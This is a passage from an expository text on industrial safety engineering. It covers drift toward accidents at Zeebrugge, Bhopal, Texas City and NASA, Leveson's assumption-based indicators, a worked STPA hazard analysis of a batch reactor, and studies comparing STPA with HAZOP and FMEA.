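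Checking interactions takes far more work than checking parts. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and some conflicts appear only when three or more parts interact. Designers can reduce the work by preventing different controllers from acting on the same equipment. Where controllers must share equipment, designers can decide in advance which has priority.

A sound priority rule depends on which controller has the better information in each situation, because the controller with priority may be misinformed. At Überlingen, the crews would have been safer if the automatic system had overruled the air traffic controller. At Bilbao, the automatic stall protection did overrule the pilots and the aircraft hit the runway, so the protection needed a different priority rule near the ground.

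The two conditions are also only as reliable as E, and the same limit applies to verifying an AI system piece by piece. An analyst could have found the conflict at Überlingen by asking what happens when a controller and TCAS disagree. At Moerdijk, they might have noticed that the level trip closed an outlet for gas, but they would probably not have predicted how fast gas could form, because the accepted description of the chemicals still rested on the 1977 test.

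## Organisations that approach an accident while their indicators look normal

The directors of a chemical company can't inspect every valve, so they follow injury rates, audit results and maintenance backlogs. These figures can stay acceptable for years while the plant's safety margin shrinks because of decisions that each seem reasonable to the people making them.

### How ordinary decisions use up a margin

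Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher, studied control systems for industrial plants and later human error and management. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

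People move around in this space as they try out different ways of working. Rasmussen compares this to the random jostling of gas molecules, except that two steady pressures also push the work towards the safety boundary. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for methods that take less effort. Nobody sees the safety boundary directly, whereas managers see costs every month and workers feel effort every day.

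Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has a margin of 12 units and loses an average of 0.1 units a month. It will reach the boundary after ten years on average, though random variation could make this happen much sooner. A safety campaign that restores 0.05 units a month doubles the average time, but only if it continues. Rasmussen likewise expects campaigns to work only while somebody keeps up the pressure.

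Backup defences make the boundary harder to see, because losing one of them usually has no visible effect. A plant might have three defences, any of which would stop a certain accident. If three departments each give up a different one to save money, counting on the other two, the plant is left with no defence, although none of the decisions looked dangerous. In terms of the containment condition, R (the set of states from which protective action still works) has shrunk while the limits have stayed the same.

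Rasmussen doubts that wider margins alone will help, because people tend to use them up. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people. The assistant boatswain had not closed the doors. The first officer should have checked them, but left the car deck early to keep the ship on schedule.

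The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were open. The company's standing orders let him assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, so he took the absence of a report as a sign that everything was normal.

Rasmussen traces the capsize to choices in several separate parts of the business:

| Area | What contributed |
|---|---|
| Ship design | A shipyard added heavy equipment |
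| Cargo | Lorry firms routinely overloaded their vehicles |
| Passengers | The ship carried too many people |
| Scheduling | Managers moved the ship to Zeebrugge and pressed crews for time |
| Harbours | The berth at Zeebrugge differed from the one at Calais, so the docking procedure changed |
| Crew | Working patterns and rules of thumb became unsafe |

The extra weight made the ship less stable, and the new berth and tight schedule made a mistake with the doors more likely. Leveson adds that the owner wanted ferries that loaded and accelerated quickly, to compete. A manager who moved a ship to another route had no particular reason to think about lorry weights or who closed the doors.

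Rasmussen points out that an analyst can easily draw this pattern after an accident, while people in separate departments are unlikely to see it in their daily work. But a light on the bridge would probably have prevented this capsize even if every department had kept working the same way.

### The tank alarm at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. Gas escaped over the city. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000.

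The operating manual required refrigeration whenever the system contained MIC, with a maximum temperature of 5 °C and an alarm at 11 °C. In June 1984 the plant turned the refrigeration off, and the MIC was then at about 15 to 20 °C. According to Leveson, managers did this to save money, raised the alarm setting from 11 to 20 °C to match, and stopped logging tank temperatures.

If so, the plant made its readings look acceptable by moving the limit. This enlarged S, the set of states that look acceptable on the instruments, while the loss of cooling shrank R. As a rule of thumb, a reaction runs two to three times as fast for every 10 K rise in temperature, so it would run four to nine times as fast at 20 °C as at 0 °C. Union Carbide acknowledged in its own report, quoted in the campaigners' account *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, that a colder tank would have left considerably more time to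 act.

Accounts of the temperature alarm at Bhopal conflict. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of the company's report, says that someone disconnected the alarm and did not reset it to a higher temperature. IChemE's database also describes it as disconnected. Bloch and Vaughen's *It Happened 40 Years Ago* (2024) shows it still set at 11 °C, which the warm tank would have exceeded all the time. The company's report is the closest of these to the events, but the company had an interest in how people understood them. In every account, the plant lost the early warning that an alarm set at 11 °C gives on a cold tank.

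The operators could also have noticed the problem from the tank's pressure, which rose from 1.1 bar at 10:20 p.m. to 1.7 bar at 11 p.m., just after a change of shift. The normal range was 1.1 to 2.7 bar, so the new operator assumed that nothing was wrong. The warning was the rise of more than half in 40 minutes, but he may not have known the earlier reading. By 12:15 a.m. the pressure had reached 3.1 bar and was climbing quickly. It was late to be crossing the limit, because the scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas was on standby and the flare that should have burned it was out of service for maintenance.

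Years of cost-cutting had contributed to these conditions. Demand for MIC had fallen after 1981, and Leveson reports that the plant halved its operating and maintenance staff. The cuts eliminated the post of the second-shift supervisor who would have overseen pipe washing.

Other changes were attempts to solve practical problems. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, reconstruct one sequence:

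1. Engineers saved money by building the tanks' vent pipes from carbon steel, which rusts, instead of stainless steel. Rust turns MIC into a solid that blocks pipes, but a constant flow of nitrogen kept moist air out.
2. The pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks were unreliable, so operators pushed it out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build up the pressure they closed the vent valve, which interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the pipes.
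3. Moist air got in, the pipes rusted, and solid deposits formed.
4. Workers began washing out the deposits with water, so they were now routinely using water next to a chemical that reacts dangerously with it.

The cheaper steel was acceptable only while nitrogen flowed, and the new way of moving MIC stopped that flow. Bloch and Vaughen think an attempt to wash the vent valve probably let the water in. Union Carbide's lawyers blamed sabotage. Either way, the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of use when the reaction began.

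### BP's injury rates

Before the explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP judged the safety of its American refineries mainly by personal injury rates. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that this had made it harder for the company to see the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents. A refinery can reduce these with handrails and gloves while its alarms and level instruments deteriorate.

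Rasmussen explained in 1997 that firms can measure their safety against frequent, small accidents by counting injuries. The rarest disasters happen too seldom for this to work, so firms must monitor their defences against them and the assumptions behind those defences.

A few years without an accident are weak evidence of safety. Suppose one refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 50 chance. The second is twenty times as likely to have one in any given year, but it still has a 90% chance of going five years without one, compared with 99.5% for the first.

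BP had received a warning about this 19 months before the Texas City explosion. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, cites a British report on major incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland. The report, published in August 2003, suggested that a focus on personal injuries could give firms a false sense of safety, and recommended separate indicators for major hazards.

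Better indicators might not have been enough. In her 2026 paper, Leveson notes that BP's audits had identified serious risks at Texas City but had not led to action, and that the refinery discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors. A low number of reports would therefore have been weak evidence that the refinery was safe.

### NASA's accepted damage

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, NASA engineers had seen warning signs and come to regard them as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

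Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage them, but engineers found damage after several flights. They analysed it, judged that enough safety margin remained, and accepted it. Similar damage on later flights fell within their experience, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures.

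Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticised one such argument. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings should not have eroded at all. The erosion was evidence that engineers did not understand the joint, so it could not serve as a measure of safety.

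NASA also relied on a second O-ring as an independent backup. According to Leveson, tests had shown many years earlier that it was not independent, but nobody entered the result in the database used for the launch decision.

A similar pattern preceded the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Leveson reports that waivers (formal permissions to depart from a requirement) had become routine. NASA was also collecting 600 safety and performance measures a month, none of which helped predict the loss. More data would not have helped unless somebody had asked which findings contradicted the reasons for thinking the shuttle was safe.

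### Checking the assumptions behind a safe design

Every safe design depends on assumptions, such as a constant flow of nitrogen through steel pipes, and risk grows when they stop being true. Leveson proposes that organisations watch systematically for signs that an assumption has become false or dangerously weak. She calls these signs assumption-based leading indicators, and adapted the idea from a method that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for army planning.

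To derive the indicators, a team works through these steps:

1. **Identify the hazards** and the ways in which people, software or equipment could bring them about.
2. **Record the assumptions** on which each safeguard depends.
3. **Ask whether each assumption could fail** during the life of the system.
4. **Protect the assumptions that could fail.** "Shaping actions" help to keep an assumption true, and "hedging actions" prepare for its failure. The team also lists foreseeable changes, called signposts, that should prompt a new analysis.
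5. **Write down the check**, including how and when somebody will make it and what they will do if the assumption is false.

In the third step, Leveson asks whether a failure is possible, not how probable it is, because estimates of rare events are often badly wrong. For example, Boeing assumed that a certain battery problem on the 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours. It occurred twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times as often as expected.

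For example, the designers of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen, assumed that airliners fly at no more than 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. If a faster airliner entered service, every TCAS unit would still pass its tests, but some of the calculations behind its advice would no longer be valid. Someone therefore has to check the assumed maximum speed against the aircraft in service.

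Moerdijk offers a fuller example, because Shell changed the catalyst there without repeating the 1977 test that had found ethylbenzene harmless to it. Leveson suggests that an indicator that checked for changes in the catalyst could have controlled this risk. A complete entry might look like this, with the other details added for illustration:

| Part of the entry | Moerdijk |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Gas forms in the reactor faster than it can escape |
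| Assumption | Ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst during warming |
| Basis | A test in 1977, at 130 °C, on the catalyst then in use |
| How it could fail | The catalyst changes, or the reactor gets hotter than in the test |
| Check | Compare the new catalyst's composition with the one tested, and look for reactions reported at other sites |
| When | Before ordering a new catalyst, and after any related incident |
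| Action | Do not warm the reactor until a new test is complete |

This check could have revealed the problem before anyone loaded the new catalyst, when the reactor's temperature and pressure could give no sign of it. It would also have cost little compared with the damage.

The indicator would have worked only if somebody had written down the assumption that the liquid was inert. People at Moerdijk regarded this as a fact and may not have thought to list it. Shell also had procedures for reviewing changes, but Leveson says people did not follow them or use them effectively. People could have neglected a new indicator too. Leveson therefore recommends agreeing on the response in advance, and perhaps making people outside the project's management responsible for the checks.

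### Do such indicators work?

There is little evidence that EWaSAP, a method that adds a search for early warning signs to the hazard analysis method STPA, prevents accidents. Leveson's 2015 paper, which BP partly funded, describes a trial of EWaSAP at a drinking-water plant. Researchers identified 43 signs, 6 of which the plant already used. Managers and staff considered 14 of the 43 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The trial shows that the method can produce signs people find useful, but not that those signs prevent accidents.

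An early version of Leveson's approach identified 250 potential risks in a new NASA safety organisation. Most did not need continual checking, so the list was more manageable than the 600 monthly measures. Leveson also recorded the assumptions behind TCAS without unreasonable effort, but acknowledges that this experience is not scientific proof.

It would be hard to prove directly that the indicators reduce major accidents. If such accidents happen once in 1,000 plant-years and the indicators halve that rate, a study would need roughly 45,000 plant-years with the indicators and as many without them to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Counting leaks instead could give results sooner, but Leveson's doubts about leaks as early warnings would still apply.

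Indicators also take up attention. If a plant checked 250 assumptions and each check gave a false alarm once in five years, staff would handle about one a week. At Bhopal, the siren sounded 20 to 30 times a week for various purposes, and people could not tell an emergency from routine use.

A deeper objection is that drift towards an accident is easy to see only in hindsight. Investigators find shortcuts, postponed repairs and tight budgets at the plant that exploded, but they seldom study similar plants that did not explode, where they might find much the same. Rasmussen himself observes that people almost never follow instructions to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule. His claim that another trigger would very likely have caused the accident anyway also cannot be tested in a single case.

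Suppose 80% of plants about to have a major accident show signs of drift, but so do 40% of other plants. If one plant in 1,000 has such an accident each year, only about one in 500 of the plants with signs will have one that year. Managers who respond to every sign will nearly always be acting on a plant that would not have had a major accident that year.

Leveson concedes that people may be able to recognise warning signs only after an accident. Her method partly addresses this by replacing a vague question about drift with specific ones. Shell could have checked whether its catalyst matched the one tested in 1977, even without knowing that an explosion would follow. A check that takes little time or money can be worthwhile even when an accident is unlikely. Hindsight can still influence which assumptions seem important enough to list, and the catalyst became an obvious choice only after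 the explosion.

Some warnings were recognisable before the accident. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide's auditors reported leaking valves, faulty pressure gauges and the practice of cleaning filters without the metal discs that keep water out of other pipes. The company did not make sure that the plant corrected these problems. An indicator that nobody was required to act on would have added little to the auditors' report.

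## Finding these hazards before an accident: STPA step by step

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which builds on STAMP, is a method for finding how a system's controllers could cause a loss before an accident happens. According to Leveson, it is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and there are international standards for it. Engineers can apply it to a finished plant or start when the design is only a rough idea.

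Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some context if a controller gave, withheld or mistimed them.
4. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, or how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the plant.

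MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* uses a common teaching example, a batch reactor with two valves. One lets in the catalyst, which starts a reaction that gives off heat. The other sends cooling water to a condenser, which carries the heat away. A computer controls both valves, and an operator starts and stops the process. Kletz's reactor, where the computer held the cooling water flow steady after a false oil signal, had the same layout.

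### Losses and hazards

The people responsible for the plant decide which losses matter to them. For this reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists deaths from exposure to a toxic chemical, and economic loss. The matching hazards are that the plant releases the chemical and that it cannot make its product.

A hazard must be a state of the whole system that its designers always want to prevent. "The catalyst valve sticks" does not qualify, because it is one possible cause of a hazard. A team that starts from sticking valves may never think of a valve that works correctly but opens at the wrong moment. "The reactor is hot" does not qualify either, because the reactor has to be hot to operate. "The reactor is in an unsafe state" is circular. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten.

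The team can then narrow a broad hazard by asking what the plant must control to prevent it. This plant must control heat to prevent a release, so the narrower hazard is that the reaction gives off heat faster than the condenser removes it. The rest of the example covers this hazard.

Reversing a hazard produces a safety constraint for the system. Here, the constraint is that cooling must keep up with the reaction. The team should also write a constraint for when prevention fails, for example that the plant must detect overheating and limit the harm. At this stage neither constraint should specify a device, because choosing one this early might lead the team to overlook a better solution.

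### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram with controllers above the things they control. Commands point down and feedback points up. The operator is at the top of this one and can tell the computer to start or stop the process. The computer can give four commands: open or close the water valve, and open or close the catalyst valve. The valves act on the reactor at the bottom.

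An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command. The valve may still jam, and the operator may ignore an alarm. The diagram leaves out cables and circuit boards. It can start simple and gain detail later. For an airliner, Leveson and Thomas first draw the pilots as a single "flight crew" and then separate their roles.

To find out what feedback a controller needs, the team works back from its responsibilities. For the reactor's computer, the result might look like this:

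| Responsibility | What the process model must include | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Provide cooling before the reaction starts | Whether the water valve is fully open | Position switch on the water valve |
| Keep the cooling on while catalyst enters | Whether the catalyst valve is shut | Position switch on the catalyst valve |
| Stop adding catalyst if cooling is lost | Whether water is flowing | Flow meter in the water pipe |

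Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before any further analysis. For instance, if the water valve has no position switch, the computer has to treat the valve as open as soon as it has sent the command to open it.

### Unsafe control actions

The team then considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard, one for each column of the table below.

MIT OpenCourseWare fills in the table for the reactor's computer as follows. X stands for a number of seconds the engineers still have to work out.

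| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | When the catalyst valve is open | – | More than X seconds after opening the catalyst valve | Before the water valve is fully open |
| Close water valve | – | While the catalyst valve is open | Before the catalyst valve closes | – |
| Open catalyst valve | – | When the water valve is not open | More than X seconds before opening the water valve | – |
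| Close catalyst valve | When the water valve is closed | – | More than X seconds after closing the water valve | Before the catalyst valve is fully closed |

Each entry needs a context, because no command here is always dangerous. The plant would not have a catalyst valve if opening it were always unsafe. "The computer opens the catalyst valve and causes an explosion" is a poor entry because it gives a result but no context, so engineers cannot turn it into a rule. "The computer opens the catalyst valve because it has the wrong water reading" is also a poor entry at this stage, because it gives a cause, and causes belong in the fourth step.

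Some entries overlap. For example, closing the water valve while the catalyst valve is open is much the same as closing it before the catalyst valve closes. The repetition adds little work, and it makes a team think about timing separately.

The six blanks need checking too, since an action that does not lead to one hazard may lead to another. If the computer never opens the catalyst valve, the reactor cannot overheat, but the plant cannot make its product either. A team that counts lost production as a loss would fill in that cell.

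Leveson and Thomas tell teams to list an unsafe action even when a safeguard, such as a relief valve, might prevent the loss. The safeguard may not be strong enough when it is needed, and nobody would deliberately program the computer to rely on it. The team also makes a table of the operator's unsafe actions, such as not pressing Stop after the plant has lost its cooling water.

### From unsafe actions to constraints

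Each entry becomes a constraint on the controller when the team reverses it:

- The computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open.
- The computer must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open.
- Once the computer starts to open the water valve, it must not stop until the valve is fully open.
- If the water valve closes, the computer must close the catalyst valve within X seconds.

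The value of X depends on how fast the batch heats up. With the made-up figures used earlier for Kletz's reactor, a batch with no cooling warms by 1.8 °C a minute. If it can safely warm by 9 °C, it reaches that limit in five minutes. X has to be much shorter than that, because the valve takes time to close and the catalyst already inside keeps the reaction going.

The rule against stopping the water valve halfway matches the mistake at Kletz's reactor. But the lecturers chose this example with a real accident in mind, so the match does not show that a team unaware of the accident would have found the problem.

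### Scenarios

In the fourth step, the team asks why a controller might take an unsafe action. Leveson and Thomas group the causes into failures of the controller itself, flawed rules for choosing commands, unsafe instructions from another controller, and a wrong process model.

Suppose the computer stops opening the water valve halfway while catalyst is entering the reactor. Scenarios for this one action might include:

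| Cause | Scenario | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed rule | After a fault signal from another machine, the computer freezes both valves | After a fault, open the water valve fully and shut the catalyst valve |
| False feedback | The position switch signals "open" when the valve is half open | Adjust the switch and compare its signal with the water flow |
| Another controller | The operator presses Stop, and the program halts both valves where they are | Make Stop shut the catalyst valve and keep the water on |
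| Controller failure | The computer loses power | Fit valves that move to their safe positions without power |

A scenario is incomplete until it includes the reason the process model is wrong. In the handbook's main example, a computer applies an aircraft's brakes automatically after landing. It may fail to do so because its process model shows that the aircraft has already stopped. This could happen if the anti-skid system briefly stops a wheel, so that the sensor correctly measures a wheel speed of zero while the aircraft is still moving. A more reliable sensor would not help, but engineers who know the cause can write a better rule for deciding when the aircraft has stopped.

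The team also looks for ways the right command might not have the right effect. The reactor's computer may command the water valve to open, but the valve may jam. Or the valve may open fully while a hand valve further up the pipe is shut, so that no water flows. A position switch on the water valve would not detect this, and the computer could then open the catalyst valve without breaking any constraint above.

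The team should therefore go back and strengthen the first one: the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless cooling water is flowing. Going back like this is a normal part of STPA.

STPA has a fixed table for identifying unsafe control actions but not for identifying the scenarios that lead to them. Two competent teams could fill in the same table and still think of different causes, so this step relies heavily on experience.

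### Thomas's formal version

Early users of STPA had the four categories to guide them but no systematic way to find the dangerous contexts. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, supplied one. It writes an unsafe control action as four items:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

SC is the source controller, T is the type (provided or not provided), CA is the control action and Co is the context. A context gives one value to each relevant variable in the process model. For the reactor, one unsafe control action is

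(computer, provided, open catalyst valve, water flow = none and catalyst valve = shut)

Writing out the context removes vague words. An engineer learns little from the rule "The space station's arm must not capture a vehicle too early." Thomas replaces it with a rule that a program can check: the arm must not capture a vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on.

The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take. If the water flow can be none, partial or full, and the catalyst valve can be shut or not shut, there are 3 × 2 = 6 contexts. The computer has four commands and can give or withhold each, so there are 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 possible unsafe control actions, before considering timing. A program can list all 48, and engineers then cross out the harmless ones.

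For the overheating hazard, 11 remain. In this table, "must" means that withholding the command is hazardous, and "must not" means that giving it is hazardous:

| Water flow | Catalyst valve | Open water valve | Close water valve | Open catalyst valve | Close catalyst valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shut | may | may | must not | may |
| None | Not shut | must | must not | must not | must |
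| Partial | Shut | may | may | must not | may |
| Partial | Not shut | must | must not | must not | must |
| Full | Shut | may | may | may | may |
| Full | Not shut | may | must not | may | may |

The entries for no flow and partial flow are identical, so engineers can merge them into "less than full". The table then reduces to three rules. The computer may open the catalyst valve only at full flow. It must never close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. If the catalyst valve is open at less than full flow, the computer must open the water valve and close the catalyst valve.

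The original list still has to include partial flow, because a team that wrote only "on" and "off" might never consider it. Thomas makes the same point about a train door, which can be partly open as well as fully open or closed.

Early analysts did not look for commands that a controller applies for too long. Thomas's procedure revealed such cases, and STPA has included them since 2011. Leveson and Thomas now describe the four categories as provably complete. The claim is logically plausible, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But a team can still fill in the categories incorrectly.

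### Checking for gaps and conflicts

Let R(SC, CA, Co) be true if the specification tells the controller to give the command in that context. Let HP be true if giving the command there leads to hazard H, and HNP if withholding it does. A safe specification must satisfy two conditions in every context:

HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ not R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

A program can test a proposed rule against these conditions. For example, the rule "after any fault signal, leave both valves as they are" fails because the computer must open the water valve when flow is partial and the catalyst valve is open, and the rule prevents this. Testing can find this flaw before a false oil signal occurs.

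A program can also check that the analysis is complete in a limited sense. It can confirm that every context has an entry for every command and that the rules decide every case where giving or withholding a command matters.

Requirements conflict when giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous in the same context. Suppose the reactor's contents react violently with water and the condenser starts to leak into them. While catalyst is entering, closing the water valve removes the cooling, but leaving it open lets water into the reactor. No specification can satisfy both requirements in that context, so the engineers have to change the design, perhaps by adding another way to cool the reactor.

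Thomas found many such conflicts in an analysis of a nuclear plant. Closing a valve in the main steam pipe can contain a leak, but it also removes one way of cooling the reactor. Thomas used four yes-or-no variables: whether a steam generator tube has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe leaks, whether the steam pipe leaks, and whether other systems provide enough cooling. Of the 16 possible contexts, 7 require the valve to close and 2 require it to stay open. In the other 7, there is a leak or rupture and too little other cooling, so closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous.

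Software can detect these conflicts but usually can't settle them. When a tube has ruptured and there is too little other cooling, Thomas assumed it may be best to leave the valve open, and said specialists should review this. The same method can reveal conflicts between safety and production, for example if a schedule requires the reactor's catalyst valve to open before the water reaches full flow.

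The number of contexts grows quickly. Twenty variables with two values each give more than a million. Thomas keeps the tables manageable in several ways:

- **Broader variables.** "Emergency" can stand for fire, smoke and toxic gas if all of them require passengers to leave a train.
- **Merged rows.** If opening the doors of a moving train is never required, the other three variables in that table don't matter, and one row replaces eight.
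- **General rules.** In the nuclear example, the rule that closing the valve is hazardous whenever other cooling is inadequate fills in eight rows at once.

### What these constraints add to limits

A limit on the reactor's temperature has the form "the temperature must always stay below 180 °C", whereas STPA constraints have the form "in this context, the controller must not take this action" or "in this context, the controller must take this action". A program can check such a constraint when the controller issues a command, while every reading is still normal.

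Suppose the computer opens the catalyst valve when no water is flowing. With the temperature rising at 1.8 °C a minute, an alarm set 18 °C above normal sounds after about ten minutes, or sooner if the reaction speeds up. By then the catalyst is in the reactor, and closing the valve will not remove it. The constraint would have blocked the command at the start. In terms of the containment condition, it keeps the plant out of states where the instrument readings look acceptable but protective action may no longer work.

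Constraints on actions turn a goal for the whole plant into requirements that a particular controller can meet. A constraint on the plant's state, such as that the catalyst valve must never be open at less than full water flow, is simpler to write, but no controller can guarantee it, because the water supply may fail while catalyst is entering. The computer can guarantee that it won't open the catalyst valve without water, and that it will command the valve to close within X seconds of losing the flow.

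Engineers used rules of this kind, called interlocks, long before STPA. STPA adds a way to work out which interlocks a plant needs and what their conditions should be. The conditions can still be wrong. For example, the interlock at the ICI plant checked whether a pump was running rather than whether liquid was flowing.

Limits are still necessary. If the reaction gives off more heat than expected, the temperature may rise even while the computer satisfies every constraint. A temperature trip can respond to the rise whatever its cause.

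### Choosing the right variables and hazards

Thomas acknowledges that the procedure still relies on the analyst to name the relevant variables and their values. The reactor table omits whether catalyst already in the reactor is still producing heat. When the water flow is partial and the catalyst valve is shut, the table allows the computer to leave the flow unchanged or even turn it off, which is dangerous if that catalyst is still producing heat.

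In Kletz's account, the catalyst was already in the reactor when the alarm sounded. If the catalyst valve had shut by then, the rule that froze both valves would have passed every check against the table, and the reactor would still have overheated. The table needs another variable for whether the reaction is giving off heat. Adding it doubles the number of contexts to 12 and the number of possible unsafe control actions to 96.

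Thomas recommends finding variables by starting from the wording of the hazard. In a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, one hazard is that the beam hits a part of the patient it must not hit. The analyst therefore needs to know where the beam will land and which areas are forbidden. Where it lands depends on the beam and the patient's position, and the patient's position depends on the table and how the patient lies on it.

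The reactor's hazard is that the reaction gives off heat faster than the condenser removes it. The heat given off depends on the temperature and the amount of catalyst in the reactor. The heat removed depends on the flow and temperature of the water and on how clean the condenser is. An analyst who works down from the hazard is more likely to notice that the position of the catalyst valve is only a stand-in for the amount of catalyst in the reactor.

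The process model must then include the new variable, and the computer needs feedback to keep that variable up to date. Position switches and a flow meter cannot show whether the reaction is still running. The plant would need something like the running estimate of released heat that Ubrich and colleagues used.

The choice of losses and hazards matters just as much. In Thomas's train example, keeping the doors closed at a platform with nobody in the doorway is not counted as hazardous, because the listed hazards do not include inconvenience to passengers. If they did, it would be.

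Engineers also have to judge correctly whether an action is dangerous in each context. Thomas leaves this judgment to them because a complete and accurate model of the plant rarely exists early in a project. A team at Moerdijk would probably have marked heating the ethylbenzene as harmless, and a program that checked the table for gaps and conflicts would have accepted that entry.

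## How well the method works, and what its critics say

STPA's supporters claim it finds hazards that older methods miss. Several groups have tested this by applying STPA and an older method to the same system. Most of these comparisons favour STPA, but the studies are small, and people who helped develop the method wrote several of them.

Apart from fault trees, the usual alternatives are HAZOP and FMEA. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a plant section by section and asks how each quantity could deviate from its intended value (no flow, for example, or too much pressure). In an FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), analysts list the ways each part could fail and work out the effects of each failure.

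### A fertiliser plant analysed twice

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. It concerns a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the system went into service, experienced specialists carried out a HAZOP and produced 436 actions, most of them on matters such as interlocks, alarms and procedures. Independent reviewers checked the results for gaps.

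The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the HAZOP had missed the need for a seal gas valve to close when a reactor called the methanator tripped. Seal gas stops process gas from leaking past a machine's moving parts.

A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the system started operating. The team knew nothing about the fire, but anticipated the fire's causes and the corrections the plant made afterwards. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time, so STPA probably took less than a quarter of the working hours. The HAZOP team also knew the system better.

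According to Leveson, the HAZOP gave too little attention to how people and automation worked together. Problems can arise, for example, when an automatic trip works in every case but one, or when an operator commands a valve to open just as the automation trips equipment downstream.

The study's design favours STPA in one respect, because an accident had already exposed a gap in the HAZOP. If each method found 90% of dangerous flaws and their misses were unrelated, STPA would find 90% of the flaws that HAZOP missed, while HAZOP, by definition, would find none of them. Researchers who started from accidents at plants that had used STPA would get the opposite result. The study therefore shows that STPA can find an important flaw that a careful HAZOP missed, but it doesn't show which method finds more flaws overall.

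The study also covers only one plant, and this account of it comes from Leveson, who created STPA. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, appears to have co-written the study. Leveson reports how many actions the HAZOP produced but not how many STPA produced, and a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer. On the other hand, Leveson points out that many published comparisons are unfair to STPA because they match HAZOP experts against people new to STPA.

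### Trials in the nuclear industry

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes a trial that the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, sponsored with 59 of its staff. The staff attended seminars on STPA and then worked in random groups of two to eight on two real systems from the industry. Professional teams had overlooked flaws in both systems that later led to actual events. Nobody told the participants this until they had handed in their results. Every group found real flaws.

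The trial suggests that engineers can learn to use STPA fairly quickly. It has the same selection problem as the fertiliser study, since the organisers chose systems in which other methods had missed something. Participants could also ask an STPA expert about the process.

In 2013, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published a comparison of hazard analysis methods for digital nuclear controls, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA. Thomas cites it as evidence, independent of STPA's developers, that STPA can be more effective than fault trees and FMEA when hazards have systemic causes.

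EPRI also worked with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, on criteria for judging such methods. These included whether a method reveals new interactions between pieces of digital equipment and whether it helps engineers set priorities. Williams and Clark report in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* that STPA and fault trees each did well, but no single method was enough. EPRI and Sandia therefore combined the two.

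In a more recent case study, *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) used STPA to analyse a backup system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant that tops up the water above spent fuel as it boils away. STPA identified all 40 failure modes that an FMEA had listed for the system's 27 components. It also identified scenarios similar to the four operator errors in the plant's existing risk model. STPA described the operator errors in more detail, but Koivisto concluded that it offered little benefit for the extra time it took.

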